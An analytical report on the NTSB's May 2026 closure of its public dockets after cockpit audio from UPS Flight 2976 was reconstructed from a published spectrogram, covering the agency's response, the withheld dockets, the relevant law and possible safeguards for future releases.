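The NTSB said in its notice that it had shut down the system to "examine the scope of the issue and evaluate solutions". It referred to images released in "NTSB investigations, including" the UPS case, although news coverage described clips from that flight only. The plural "investigations" suggests that the agency already thought the problem affected its archive. It had published images of cockpit sound for more than 20 years, and there was no technical reason for the UPS image to be the only one that contained speech.

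The spokesperson who told CNN that nobody knew audio could be recreated from a picture also defended publishing such material. "We show our work," the spokesperson said, in remarks Skores reported. The agency now wanted to be sure that nothing else in the docket "could compromise anybody's privacy". The spokesperson probably meant only recoverable audio, because the rest of the remark was about digital re-creation. Checking for every privacy risk would be a much larger task than finding spectrograms, since accident files also contain photographs, interviews and personal details.

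Another spokesman, Peter Knudson, gave NPR a fuller explanation at the end of May, in a story carried by Michigan Public. He said the agency had "longstanding procedures" to protect cockpit recordings and had removed public access while it reviewed its material and considered further safeguards. He attributed the problem to artificial intelligence, a term the notice had not used.

Neither the notice nor Knudson's statement described the publication of the image as a mistake. One reader replied that the NTSB should have admitted in its announcement that it "screwed up" and had "inadvertently released" the audio. The criticism is fair, because someone who read only the notice would learn that "individuals" had done something new with the agency's images, but not that the agency had published voices it was obliged to protect. The agency came closest to accepting responsibility when it conceded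 ignorance in its remark to CNN.

### Homendy's statement and the requests to remove the clips

In her own statement on X, Homendy called it "deeply troubling" that emerging technology could extract cockpit audio from "visualized data we share to help the public understand" an accident. She confirmed the public docket was "offline for now" and said the agency was taking steps to address the issue. Claburn quotes her as "urging X, Reddit, and others to take such disgusting, manipulated posts down".

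Claburn reported at 00:20 UTC on 23 May that rebuilt audio was still available on X. This was about 29 hours after the shutdown announcement and more than two hours after the docket system reopened. X may have removed some posts without saying so, and it is not publicly known whether Reddit removed any. The coverage of Homendy's request includes no reply from either company.

Without being asked, McElhone, the turbine maker, kept his version private, and Jalopnik told its readers it would not link to the recording or the spectrogram.

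Even a willing platform would have found the request hard to carry out. According to Claburn, somebody had also reconstructed the accident with a flight simulator and the published transcript. A video like that contains the crew's words but no sound from their recording. Moderators would have had to tell the two kinds of clip apart, often from a short caption, and keep looking, because anyone who had saved the PDF could make a new version in minutes. Removal could not have stopped someone determined to find the audio, but it could have kept others, including the crew's relatives and colleagues, from coming across it in their feeds.

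Many people also learned from the agency's announcement that the clips existed. Copies of the NTSB (2026) post on X show 162,233 views after about three hours and 333,672 after about 14. How many of those readers looked for the audio is unknown. The agency could hardly have taken down its whole docket system without explaining why, but it could have left out the technique. It could have said, truthfully, that it was reviewing files for protected material, which would have given readers less information about where to look.

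### Unions, UPS and the families

Homendy spoke of respect for victims and their families, but the public record of these three days includes almost nothing from the families. CNN, NPR and WDRB, which reported from the city where the crash happened, quoted no relatives, pilots' union or UPS representatives.

The only account of the unions' position comes from an article on the website AeroXplorer. *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* (Smits, 2026) reports that pilot unions and cargo carrier associations had asked platforms to remove the recordings because of the harm to the crew's families, and that UPS had not commented on the clips but supported the investigation. The article names no union or official. It also dates the spread of the clips to the days after the crash, six months too early, and describes the preliminary report as still to come, although the NTSB had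 published it in November 2025. A union request would be consistent with pilots' long campaign for secrecy, but this article is poor evidence that one was made.

The families' silence is understandable, and some also had legal reasons for caution. On 7 May, 12 days before the docket opened, lawyers for more than 100 people and several businesses sued UPS, Boeing and others over the crash, naming the captain's estate among the defendants. The case against the estate ended in October, but in May the captain's relatives were facing a negligence claim while strangers posted approximations of the crew's voices. The clips could have shaped how the public judged the crew, for better or worse.

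### Whether closing every docket was justified

The best defence of the shutdown is that the agency did not know which files contained recoverable speech. It had no written rule for publishing sound studies, so it may not have had a list of them. Manley's post had told the public that an image in a docket might be turned into cockpit audio, and the clips had since proved it. While the system stayed open, anyone could search other dockets for similar images, and McElhone's experience suggested that converting one took minutes. Closing everything immediately stopped new downloads from the agency's site, and staff did not have to decide under pressure which images were safe.

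Geryani (2026), in *AI Was Used to Recreate the Voices of Dead Pilots*, goes further, arguing that the NTSB had no "surgical fix" and could only cut off access. This claim is too strong for the UPS docket. Manley had identified the image, so the agency could have removed that PDF and left the maintenance records, testimony exhibits and video in place. Geryani's argument is more convincing for the rest of the archive, where staff first had to find the images.

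MiGFlug claims that every spectrogram the NTSB or its foreign counterparts ever released "remains online somewhere". This is close to true for the UPS image, because people had already downloaded it and posted the results, and closing the docket could not remove those copies. For older files, the claim is a guess. Studies from well-known crashes probably survive in private collections and web archives. But until May 2026 few people had a reason to save a plot from an obscure accident, and some of those images may have been public only on the NTSB's own site. The shutdown therefore did little to protect the UPS audio, but it may have done more to protect recordings in dockets that nobody had yet searched for speech.

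The shutdown mostly affected people with no interest in cockpit audio. Geryani lists researchers, journalists, safety advocates and the families of crash victims among those who lost access to records they were entitled to see, and lawyers lost access too. Geryani gives no example of a person who missed a deadline or dropped a story, and the closure lasted little more than one working day, so the actual harm was probably small. But nobody could have known on Thursday afternoon that the closure would be so short. A lawyer with a filing due the next day would have had no reopening date to plan around and no alternative contact. The agency could have reduced the disruption at almost no risk by offering to send unrelated documents on request.

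Keys's objection, that an agency should never withdraw a whole repository of public records, applies even if the outage is short and does little harm. Another person who replied to the NTSB predicted that all investigations would "just stay secret", which the reopening a day later disproved. Keys's absolute rule is hard to defend, since it would have required the agency to keep distributing images that it had good reason to think revealed protected speech. A narrower and more persuasive objection is that most of the files had nothing to do with cockpit recordings, and the agency needed a reason to close those too.

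The NTSB might have been able to close only the dockets for investigations that involved a recorder. Small private aircraft generally carry no CVR, so the dockets on their accidents contain no cockpit recording and could have stayed open. Readers could already search the docket system by mode of transport, but that would not have been enough to separate airliners from light aircraft. Some rail and marine files would also have needed checking, because the law protects voice recordings from those vehicles too. The agency has not said whether its software could close a selected group of dockets quickly. If it could not, a complete shutdown was the only fast way to protect the files at risk.

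On that assumption, closing everything for a day was a reasonable precaution. A closure of a week or a month would have been harder to justify, because the agency could have reopened the files with no recorder while it checked the others. It restored most of the collection on Friday and kept 41 or 42 investigations closed for further review.

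## The reopening and the 41 or 42 investigations kept closed

When the docket system came back on the evening of Friday 22 May 2026, the dockets for UPS Flight 2976 and 41 other investigations were still closed. By 30 May the UPS docket was open again and 41 dockets remained under review. The NTSB does not appear to have given a later count, named the other accidents or explained how it chose them.

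### The counts of 42 and 41

The figure of 41 is better attested because it comes from NTSB spokesman Peter Knudson. He told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that the agency had restored most of its dockets, including the one for Flight 2976, and was still reviewing 41. *NTSB Restores Public Docket as It Reviews AI Recreated Cockpit Audio*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, includes Flight 2976 among 42 closed investigations but gives no source for the number.

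Both figures could be right, because reopening one of 42 dockets leaves 41. Neither report explains the difference, so this is an inference. The agency could also have cleared several dockets that week and closed others as it found more images.

If the simple subtraction is right, the review released only one investigation in its first eight days, the widely publicized UPS case. The pace was less slow than it seems, because the period included a weekend and Memorial Day and had only four working days. The NTSB also had reasons to deal with the UPS docket first, since it already knew which image had caused the problem and the investigation was still under way.

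The exact day the UPS docket reopened is not public. It was closed for at least as long as the general outage, which lasted a little over a day, and for at most nine days. A copy of the NTSB notice saved on 30 May still described the whole docket system as temporarily unavailable, eight days after most of it had reopened. The agency had probably just not updated the page.

### What the NTSB was looking for

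Some descriptions of the review are broader than others. Knudson's phrase "investigative materials" could cover almost anything in a docket, as could the remark about privacy that Skores quoted. Particle.news described the work more narrowly, as "auditing released spectrograms", but quoted no official.

The narrow description fits the agency's actions best. The NTSB could not have checked thousands of dockets for every kind of private information before Friday evening, but a search for images of cockpit audio could have produced a short list quickly. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 42 investigations were at most about 2% of the collection.

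### How staff could find the files

The most obvious method is to search by title, because the NTSB has often filed sound spectrum studies as separate documents with descriptive names. Its study of American Airlines Flight 587 is Exhibit 12-B in the docket, with "Sound Spectrum Study" on the cover. When the NTSB opened the docket on Atlas Air Flight 3591, it listed a sound spectrum study separately from the cockpit transcript. A search for "sound spectrum study" should find both documents in minutes.

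A title search would miss a spectrogram in a document with a different name, such as an engine performance report, a manufacturer's submission or a set of hearing slides. A full-text search would find more of them, but it fails on old paper files scanned as images without searchable text. The agency could also have used its own work records, since the Vehicle Recorder Division assigns the studies and may have lists or case files that identify them regardless of their published titles.

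The NTSB has not said which of these methods it used, but its staff did not have time to read the whole collection page by page. The Atlas Air docket alone contains more than 3,000 pages of factual reports. One person spending 30 seconds on each page would need 25 hours without a break to look through them, and the two announcements that marked the outage were less than 27 hours apart. With thousands of dockets to clear, staff must have relied on titles, searches, existing records or some automatic way of detecting images.

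A quick search of this kind can miss material. On 22 May the agency reopened the dockets in which it had found no reason for further review, but that finding does not establish that they contain no recoverable speech. A spectrogram on page 60 of a report about something else, for example, could have gone back online with the rest, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

### What a reviewer must decide about each image

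A reviewer who finds a spectrogram needs to know what sound it shows to tell whether it exposes anyone's voice. The UPS study, for example, also included test sounds from another aircraft. A plot of an alarm that an engineer switched on in a parked MD-11 would not reveal anything the pilots who died had said.

The reviewer can compare the time axis of a plot from an accident recording with the transcript to see whether anyone was speaking, and check the frequency axis to see whether the plot covers the range that carries speech. The seven filtered images from Flight 587 would pass this check because they stop at 100 Hz. If a plot does cover speech, the reviewer needs to examine the image stored in the PDF, which can contain far more detail than the page shows on screen.

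The most direct way to test a doubtful image is to rebuild the audio and listen. Reading the official transcript primes a listener to hear its words, so a fairer test would compare it with what someone who has not read it writes down. But the public usually has the transcript, so a cautious reviewer would also want to know what a listener who has read it can make out.

The test also creates a problem for the agency, because a reviewer who successfully rebuilds the sound has heard an approximation of the cockpit recording. Under the agency's handbook, only four people may hear such a recording without asking permission. The NTSB has not said whether it applies the same access rules to rebuilt audio, or whether its staff carried out such tests.

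If an image reveals speech, the reviewer has to decide whether to remove the whole study, remove one page or replace the image with a less revealing version. The same image may also be in a final report or presentation elsewhere on the agency's website, and closing the docket does not remove those copies. The NTSB has not said whether it checked them.

The agency has confirmed the beginning of this process and one result, but very little in between.

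| Step | What the NTSB has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Close public access to all dockets | Confirmed in its notice |
| Search the collection for images of cockpit sound | A review of investigative materials, with no method given |
| Reopen the dockets that need no further review | Confirmed for most dockets |
| Examine each remaining image for recoverable speech | A continuing review of 41 dockets, with no test or standard given |
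| Remove, replace or keep each image | Evaluation of "additional safeguards", with no details |
| Reopen the reviewed docket | Confirmed for Flight 2976 only |

### What is known about the withheld dockets

The NTSB does not appear to have published a list of the investigations it kept closed. Its notice mentions only the Flight 2976 accident, and neither Michigan Public nor Particle.news names another withheld investigation, so the years, places and types of transport are unknown. Most of the 42 probably involved aircraft large enough to carry a cockpit voice recorder, but this is an inference from the concern about cockpit sound.

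Nobody can work out which investigations stayed closed by looking up accidents that had a sound spectrum study, because the rule the NTSB applied is unknown. Flight 587 and Atlas Air Flight 3591 both had such a study, but there is no evidence that the agency withheld either docket. Staff might have cleared the filtered Flight 587 images at once, or they might have kept every docket with a sound spectrum study closed until someone could examine it.

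The figure of 42 is the number of investigations the agency wanted to look at further, not the number of leaked recordings. All of them might contain recoverable speech, or Flight 2976 might be the only one that does.

The agency seems to have closed whole dockets rather than single documents. Knudson counted dockets, and Particle.news described entire investigations as closed. The NTSB also spoke of restoring access to the UPS docket, which would have been unnecessary if it had removed only the suspect studies. But no official statement specifies exactly what readers could open in the other 41.

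In a docket the size of Atlas Air's, closing everything to protect a 15-page study like the one on Flight 587 would hide about 200 pages for each suspect page. A brief closure could be justified because the same plot might appear in several documents and staff would need time to find each copy. That justification weakens once they have searched the docket, since the agency could then publish the rest with a note in place of the missing study.

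An outsider could have tried in late May to list the dockets still closed by checking which ones failed to open, but the list would have been unreliable because some older paper dockets had never been put online. A reader who found nothing for a 1990s accident could not tell whether the agency was reviewing the file or had never digitised it.

Publishing the list would have easily solved that problem. Each investigation has a number, such as DCA26MA024 for the UPS crash, where 26 is the federal fiscal year and the second A stands for aviation. With a list of 42 such numbers, lawyers, researchers and relatives would have known which files to ask about, and everyone else could have seen how far back the affected investigations went.

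The NTSB has not said why it kept the list private. One plausible reason is that people had already rebuilt cockpit audio for fun and could have used the list to choose which accidents to look for in web archives and private collections. The University of North Texas, for example, holds an archived copy of the Flight 587 study, which the NTSB cannot withdraw by closing its docket. A copy of a more revealing study could also survive this way.

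This argument supports a delay of some weeks while staff find out which images could be used to rebuild audio, but not leaving someone who asks about a particular accident without an answer. The agency could confirm privately that the docket was under review and send the documents unrelated to sound, without publishing anything that helped people search for audio.

### The Flight 2976 docket after its return

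No public source documents whether the spectrogram came back with the rest of the UPS docket. Knudson said that access had been restored, but Michigan Public did not report whether the NTSB had removed the sound study, replaced its images or put the original file back.

The last of these is the least likely, since restoring the file that had prompted the shutdown would have let anyone rebuild the audio again. The NTSB presumably removed or altered the image, but confirming this would require comparing the restored file with a copy from before the shutdown.

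That comparison has to be document by document, because the docket was due to grow anyway. Closing the hearing on 20 May, Homendy said that the record would stay open for exhibits admitted during the hearing (NTSB, 2026). The parties and witnesses would receive the transcript within seven days and could send corrections until 19 June. The transcript and all the material entered into the record would then join the public docket. The docket could therefore have more files and pages in June than in May and still lack the spectrogram.

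The closure did not necessarily delay this work, because the parties were to receive the hearing transcript directly. But it left the public without the exhibits when interest in the hearing was highest.

The NTSB's hearing page does not establish whether the original spectrogram image is back. A copy from September 2026 gives the investigation number and mentions no restriction or removed document, but the agency had evidently not kept the page up to date. It still said that the docket "will be opened" before the hearing, which had taken place four months earlier.

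### The status of the review in December 2026

The last public count dates from 30 May. It is not known how many of the 41 dockets had reopened by December, or whether the review has ended. Three announcements on the NTSB's website between 28 August and 15 September concerned other matters, but they are only a small sample of the agency's output. The NTSB could also have reopened the files one at a time without announcing it, as it may have done with the UPS docket, whose return became known when a spokesman answered a reporter.

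## Whether the release, the copies and the closure were lawful

No court appears to have ruled on the NTSB's publication of the UPS spectrogram, the clips people made from it or the closure of the dockets. The text of the law settles some of the questions, but others depend on how a judge would read a few words that Congress wrote with tapes and transcripts in mind.

### Whether the spectrogram was part of the recording

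Section 1114(c) bars the Board from publicly disclosing "any part" of a cockpit recording, which plainly covers even a short sound file. The section does not define "recording", and the NTSB has not said whether it considers the UPS image one. Its notice said that individuals had reconstructed "approximations" of the audio, so the agency could argue that it had itself released only an analysis.

The argument that the NTSB broke the ban is that the UPS spectrogram was a copy of the recording, since ordinary software could turn it back into speech. The image lacked the phase but kept enough for strangers to hear the pilots' words and tone. An MP3 file also discards some of the original sound, yet the Board could hardly publish a cockpit recording as an MP3 on the ground that the copy was incomplete. On this reading, "any part" covers poor copies too.

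The closest court decision gives this reading some support. A law firm asked the NTSB for a passenger's mobile phone video of a cockpit. The agency refused, although no installed recorder had made the video, and a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania upheld the refusal. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *Wolk Law Firm v. NTSB* (2019), the judge held that the ban protects recordings made of the cockpit and that "the manner of recording is immaterial". By that reasoning, the ban might also cover a spectrogram because it contains cockpit speech.

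*Chevron and FOIA Exemption 3 Statutes*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, argues that the judge read the law too broadly, because Congress protected "recorder recordings" and "cockpit voice recorder" is the industry's name for a particular device that must meet precise requirements. This is a good objection to the ruling on the phone video, but it does little to help the NTSB in the UPS case, because the sound came from such a device. The *Wolk* decision is weak authority for either side, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and the case did not involve an image of sound.

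The NTSB could counter that Congress banned the release of transcripts separately, which would have been unnecessary if "any part" of a recording included everything derived from it. But a transcript contains no sound, so Congress would have needed to name it even if it intended the ban on recordings to cover the audio in every format.

The agency has a better argument from engine noise. The ban on releasing recordings is not limited to speech, so it covers engine noise as well as conversation. If an image counts as a recording whenever software can turn it back into sound, then releasing a detailed spectrogram of a fan tone is also illegal, even with no voice in it. The Board would have been breaking the law for decades by releasing studies that exposed nobody's voice. Congress amended the section in 2000 and 2018 without changing the practice, although few members are likely to have known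 of it.

A judge could avoid that result by applying the ban only to images with recoverable speech. This limit fits the law's purpose but is not in its text. The better reading is probably that the UPS image was part of the recording, because the public could use it to reconstruct the voices that Congress had told the Board to keep private. A judge who relied on the ordinary meaning of "recording" could reasonably disagree, since few people would use that word for a chart in a PDF.

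A judge would decide independently what "any part" means and would not be bound by the NTSB's interpretation. Courts once deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, and Notice & Comment argued in 2019 that it should usually apply to secrecy laws of this kind. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

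Ignorance would not excuse a breach, because the ban has no exception for accidental disclosure. The ban also carries no penalty, since section 1114 is not among the provisions of the NTSB's governing law that the U.S. Code lists as carrying fines or prison terms. A pilot's relative could perhaps have sued for an order to take the image down under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but that act does not provide for damages.

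### Whether the people who rebuilt or posted the audio broke the law

Section 1114(c) binds only the Board. Two other confidentiality rules in section 1114, on voluntarily submitted safety information and on foreign investigations, also bind "any agency receiving information from the Board". Congress therefore knew how to extend a ban beyond the Board, but it extended these two only to other government agencies. No rule in section 1114 covers a member of the public who downloads a published file.

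The neighbouring provisions do not apply to these people either. Section 1154 controls what litigants may obtain and what courts may do with it. Section 1155 sets a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day for breaking certain investigation rules, and a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly removing or hiding wreckage. Neither penalty covers computing sound from a picture. People who had never worked on the investigation also had not signed the nondisclosure agreements that bind the transcript group.

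Some accounts nevertheless say the users broke the law. OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states in a summary marked as AI-generated that rebuilding and sharing the audio "violated federal privacy laws". A summary above an article in Flying also states that the practice "violates federal law". Neither summary identifies a provision that applies to private individuals.

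The mistake may come from the NTSB's notice, in which the agency wrote that it does not release cockpit audio and that "Federal law prohibits such public release". In context, "such" means release by the NTSB, but a hurried reader could easily think the law prohibits anyone from releasing the audio.

The pilots' relatives might sue under state law if someone posted a clip, claiming invasion of privacy or emotional distress, but the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned an award of damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name. The newspaper had copied the name from a report that a sheriff's department had left in its press room. The Court held that the state could not punish the paper for publishing truthful information it had obtained lawfully, unless the punishment served an interest of the highest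 order.

The comparison favours the people who posted clips, because the NTSB had also put the information within public reach by mistake. But it is not exact, because the newspaper copied a name that anyone could read, while the people who rebuilt the audio had to process an image to extract voices that the agency did not know it had released. A clip altered and passed off as accurate would also have a weaker claim to protection as truthful information.

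There is no public sign that anyone was charged or sued for rebuilding or posting the audio. At the end of May, Manley spoke to NPR of possible "serious legal consequences" but did not name a law. Homendy asked X and Reddit to remove the posts, but section 1114 does not give the NTSB the power to order a platform to do so.

### Whether the NTSB could close its dockets

The agency's most specific duty was to publish the relevant parts of the UPS transcript at the time of the hearing. It did so when it opened the docket on 19 May, but withdrew them along with everything else two days later. The statute sets a time for publication but doesn't require the transcript to stay online for any particular period. This favours the agency, but withdrawing a transcript indefinitely after two days would defeat the purpose of the duty.

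Section 845.31 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Public docket*, provides that the docket "shall be made available to any person for review". The docket must include hearing exhibits, and the agency must add other material as it becomes available. The rule has no exception for a security problem or a file review, so read alone, it forbids closing any docket.

However, the rule makes dockets available "as described in" section 801.30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Records from accident investigations*. Under that section, the NTSB compiles a docket "upon completion" of an investigation and then puts it on its website. This is hard to reconcile with section 845.31, which plainly allows the agency to open a docket long before an investigation ends, as it often does and did for Flight 2976. The agency could argue that its duty to keep a docket online begins only when the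 case is complete. On that argument, the public had a weaker right to the UPS docket, which had caused the problem, than to the thousands of older files that the NTSB closed with it.

A 2024 law also puts pressure on the agency. It required the NTSB to put all docket records online by a deadline that passed five days before the shutdown. According to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk, the agency must brief two congressional committees every year until the work is finished, and tell them how many dockets it could not put online and why. Congress evidently expected some gaps, but it did not give the NTSB general permission to take dockets down again.

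The NTSB's best defence is that its duties conflicted. A regulation cannot override a statute, so section 845.31 could not oblige the agency to keep distributing images that section 1114(c) required it to withhold. The 2024 law is harder to set aside because it is also a statute. Still, a court would try to interpret the two statutes consistently, and Congress probably did not intend a general order to digitise files to repeal the ban on disclosing cockpit recordings.

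None of these provisions guarantees uninterrupted access, so closing the docket system for about a day while staff looked for protected material was probably lawful. A lawsuit over the closure would have achieved little, because the NTSB reopened most of the system before a judge could have ruled.

The NTSB's decision to keep some dockets closed for review is harder to justify. Its duties conflicted only over the images that might reveal protected sound, and section 845.31 still required it to make available the maintenance records, photographs and interviews in the same dockets. Each extra week also weakened the claim that staff needed time to search. A closure of many months would be difficult to defend unless the NTSB could show why it had not restored the other documents, but nobody outside the agency knows how long the review lasted.

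The NTSB has some discretion over what belongs in a docket. Its rules define a public docket as records that it "deemed pertinent to the investigation" (Code of Federal Regulations, section 801.3), and the 2024 law adopts the same definition. The agency might therefore argue that it could reclassify a spectrogram as not pertinent and remove it permanently. That argument would be odd for an image that investigators had included because it helped them study an unexplained sound. The ban on releasing cockpit recordings would be a more honest basis for removing it.

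### How the Freedom of Information Act treats this material

People could still request the contents of a withheld docket under section 1114(a) and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but both allow the NTSB to refuse to release protected material.

The main protection for cockpit recordings is FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute keeps secret. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of material to be withheld. According to Notice & Comment, the Colorado court recognised section 1114(c) as such a statute in 1993, when it considered the United Airlines 585 tape, and the NTSB relied on the section five times in the 2018 fiscal year. The *Wolk* judge agreed that the section leaves the agency no choice. Most FOIA exemptions, by contrast, permit an agency to withhold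 a record but do not forbid it to release one.

Exemption 3 would not justify withholding a whole docket, because the NTSB's FOIA rules require it to "take reasonable steps to segregate and release nonexempt material". If someone requested everything in a withheld docket, the agency could perhaps withhold the sound study, but it would have to release the rest unless another exemption applied.

Requesting the original UPS spectrogram under FOIA would be a direct way to get a ruling on "any part". If the NTSB refused, the requester could sue, and the judge would have to consider the refusal afresh. The requester could also point to the earlier release, because an agency can lose an exemption for information it has already made public. In *Cottone v. Reno* (1999), a federal appeals court ordered the release of wiretap recordings that prosecutors had played in open court, although a statute otherwise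 protected them. The NTSB could reply that it had never knowingly released any voices and had withdrawn the file within days. It is uncertain how a court would apply the precedent to such a mistake.

Even if a judge decided that a spectrogram was not part of a recording, the NTSB could invoke Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. In the leading precedent, The New York Times asked NASA for a tape of the astronauts aboard the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, and NASA refused. By the Justice Department's account of the appeal, it was beyond dispute that the astronauts had discussed nothing personal on the tape. The court still held that the tape contained personal information, because it would reveal "the sound and inflection of the crew's voices" in their last seconds.

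That ruling did not end the case, because Exemption 6 requires a court to weigh privacy against the public interest. American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law* reports that the trial judge, Norma Johnson, then kept the tape closed. She reasoned that the public would learn nothing about how NASA operated from the astronauts' tone. The same reasoning would favour withholding the UPS image. Manley learned from the rebuilt audio that the pilots sounded calm, which is information about them, not the NTSB. A requester could answer that the ringing sound bears on the quality of a federal investigation, but the agency could meet that interest by releasing a plot with the speech frequencies removed.

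### Cockpit recordings in court

Litigants can separately seek the real recording under section 1154 of the U.S. Code, which limits discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which parties obtain evidence from each other and from outsiders. A party can get the recording only if a judge finds, after a private review, that a fair trial requires it, and the judge must seal it if it becomes evidence. A court can order production of the unpublished parts of a transcript only if the recording itself is unavailable.

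The route does not help members of the public. The firm in *Wolk* tried to use section 1154 to support its FOIA request, and the judge agreed with the NTSB that the section applies to litigation over crashes. Courts have cited the section in suits over air crashes at Charlotte, Taipei and Lexington, and over the East Palestine train derailment, according to a list of cases published with the U.S. Code. Those decisions all came before the UPS audio appeared, so it is an open question how section 1154 applies to sound rebuilt from a published image.

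The limits on discovery probably do not apply, because a lawyer who downloads a public image and runs software on it has not obtained anything through discovery. The section's restriction on using a "still image" does not cover a spectrogram, because the section defines the term as an image from a video recorder.

The sealing rule is more likely to matter, since it applies to any cockpit recording that a party offers as evidence, however the party got it. If rebuilt audio counts as a recording, the judge must seal it even though anyone can find a copy online. Otherwise, the ordinary rules of evidence apply. Federal courts normally require the original recording, or an accurate duplicate, to prove what is on it. A noisy estimate by an unknown person would be hard to admit under that standard, and the original still exists.

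A lawyer might find the clips more useful for getting access to the original recording. In the lawsuit against UPS and Boeing, for example, a party could play a clip privately to the judge to show that the crew's tone conveyed something missing from the transcript, and argue that a fair trial required the original. The other side could answer that the clip proved nothing until someone had compared it with the original, but that would give the judge a reason to listen to the original, which section 1154 allows in private.

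## What accident dockets publish since the review, and what could be published safely

The NTSB does not appear to have announced any new rule on spectrograms since May 2026. The spokesman quoted by Michigan Public at the end of that month mentioned "additional safeguards" but did not name any. Evidence of a change in practice would have to come from the dockets themselves, and what is known of those opened since June is inconclusive.

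### Rules and announcements

The NTSB's *2026 News Archive* (2026) lists eight news releases between 30 July and 21 September, none of them about docket policy. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency pressed lawmakers that summer to reconcile House and Senate measures prompted by the collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington. There is no sign of a bill on spectrograms.

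The *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) is still the NTSB's newest public guidance on cockpit recorders. According to its preface, staff will sometimes have to depart from the guidance to suit a particular investigation. A manager could therefore have told specialists to leave spectrograms out of dockets without revising the handbook or telling the public.

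In a July 2026 copy of its *Open Government* page, the NTSB still describes the docket system as containing "all public electronic documents pertaining to accident investigations". This is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the description would be true however much the agency withheld.

The agency was adding privacy checks to part of its publishing before the UPS crash. Its *Open Data Plan 2025-2026* (August 2025) described building legal, privacy and security reviews into the release of datasets, with final approval from legal and privacy officers. The UPS spectrogram went online nine months later. Either these checks did not cover docket exhibits, which are mostly documents, or the reviewers did not recognise the image as a risk.

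The same plan includes digitising old dockets on microfiche. This could put old spectrograms online for the first time, so the agency needs to check these files as well as new ones. The plan also proposes change logs for heavily used datasets. If the NTSB kept such logs for dockets, readers would not have to compare saved copies to see when it removed or replaced an exhibit.

### Dockets opened since June 2026

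The best-reported docket of this period covers a Learjet 55 air ambulance that crashed in Philadelphia on 31 January 2025. According to AVweb's *NTSB Releases New Video, Investigative Details From Fatal Philadelphia Learjet Accident*, the NTSB added material on 18 August 2026, bringing the docket to 59 items, including surveillance videos, some audio recordings and a report on the cockpit voice recorder.

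AVweb mentions no sound spectrum study, but investigators had no cockpit audio to analyze. *NTSB Docket on the Philadelphia Medevac Crash Shows the FAA Never Inspected* (de Vries, 2026) reported that the recorder had probably been broken for years, and Flying's *NTSB Releases New Details on Fatal Philadelphia Learjet Crash* also describes it as nonfunctioning. The audio in the docket must therefore come from something other than the crash flight's cockpit recorder. Its presence suggests that the NTSB has not stopped publishing sound altogether.

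A Boeing 767 that left the runway in Miami on 6 September 2026 had a usable cockpit recording. Three days later, the NTSB (2026) described the contents in words and said a written transcript would follow. This is not evidence of a new policy, because the agency has long handled cockpit recordings this way and an early update would not normally include a sound study.

Testing whether the NTSB has changed what it publishes would require a docket on an aircraft with a working recorder and a sound that investigators could not identify by ear. No such docket is known among those opened between June and early December 2026. If one appears with a sound study containing only text and numbers, that would suggest a change, though it could also reflect one specialist's choice.

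### Investigators in other countries

No foreign investigator appears to have announced a change since May 2026, including France's Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), which sent a member to the Flight 587 sound study. It is unclear whether the BEA's reports contain spectrograms detailed enough to reveal speech.

Foreign agencies may be less exposed, because most publish a report but no equivalent of the NTSB docket. They select the images that support their findings, while a docket can hold every plot in an exhibit. But a detailed spectrogram in a report is just as easy to convert to audio. A 2010 European Union regulation restricts cockpit recordings and their transcripts to safety investigation unless a court or other competent authority allows another use. Like the American statute, it does not mention images of sound.

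Investigations often cross borders, so one agency's safeguards may fail if another publishes the same image. The NTSB and the BEA have had a formal agreement since at least 2001, when the NTSB attached it to that year's edition of its *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation*. Such an agreement would be a sensible place for a shared rule on spectrograms.

### Describing the sound in words and numbers

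The following comparison of safeguards is analysis, not NTSB policy.

The simplest measure is to leave the image out and state when the sound began, its frequency, and how its pitch and loudness changed. Speech can't be recovered from such a description, but outside experts can still use it to analyze the sound if the figures are precise. For example, the two tones on the UPS recording were at about 2.1 and 6.35 kilohertz, a ratio close to three. A single buzzer can produce both a tone and another at exactly three times its frequency, so the two might have come from one source.

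The rounded figures are too imprecise to show whether one tone is three times the frequency of the other. A tone that rounds to 2.1 kilohertz could be anywhere from 2,050 to 2,150 Hz, and three times that is 6,150 to 6,450 Hz. If the agency gave both frequencies to the nearest hertz, an expert could check whether the higher one is three times the lower to within about 2 Hz. A table with a new reading every tenth of a second would also show whether the two tones drifted together, as they should if they came from the same source.

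The NTSB could also generate a clip of the ringing from such a table. Mechanics and pilots might recognise the sound, and the clip would contain nothing from the cockpit except the measured tones.

This approach requires readers to trust the investigators' choice of what to measure. If a specialist overlooked a third tone, the table would not show it. A table could also leak speech. Listeners can often understand a sentence made from only three whistles that follow the main resonances of a voice, and a table of the few strongest frequencies at each instant, whatever their source, could supply the frequencies for those whistles. To prevent this, the specialist should list only the tone under study.

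### Shrinking, averaging and cropping the image

An image of the audio lets readers look for sounds that investigators missed. The difficulty is removing speech while keeping steady tones, which is possible because the two change at different speeds. A steady tone needs fine frequency detail but little detail in time. Speech needs much less frequency detail but more detail in time, and people in hearing experiments have understood it when it was reduced to the changing loudness of about four broad frequency bands.

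The figures below are for the example plot used earlier to explain resolution. It shows 30 seconds of sound up to 8,000 Hz in an image 3,000 pixels wide and 800 high. The full audio would need 480,000 samples.

| Version of the plot | Time per column | Frequency per row | Values in the image | Values per audio sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10 milliseconds | 10 Hz | 2,400,000 | 5 |
| Half the width and height | 20 milliseconds | 20 Hz | 600,000 | 1.25 |
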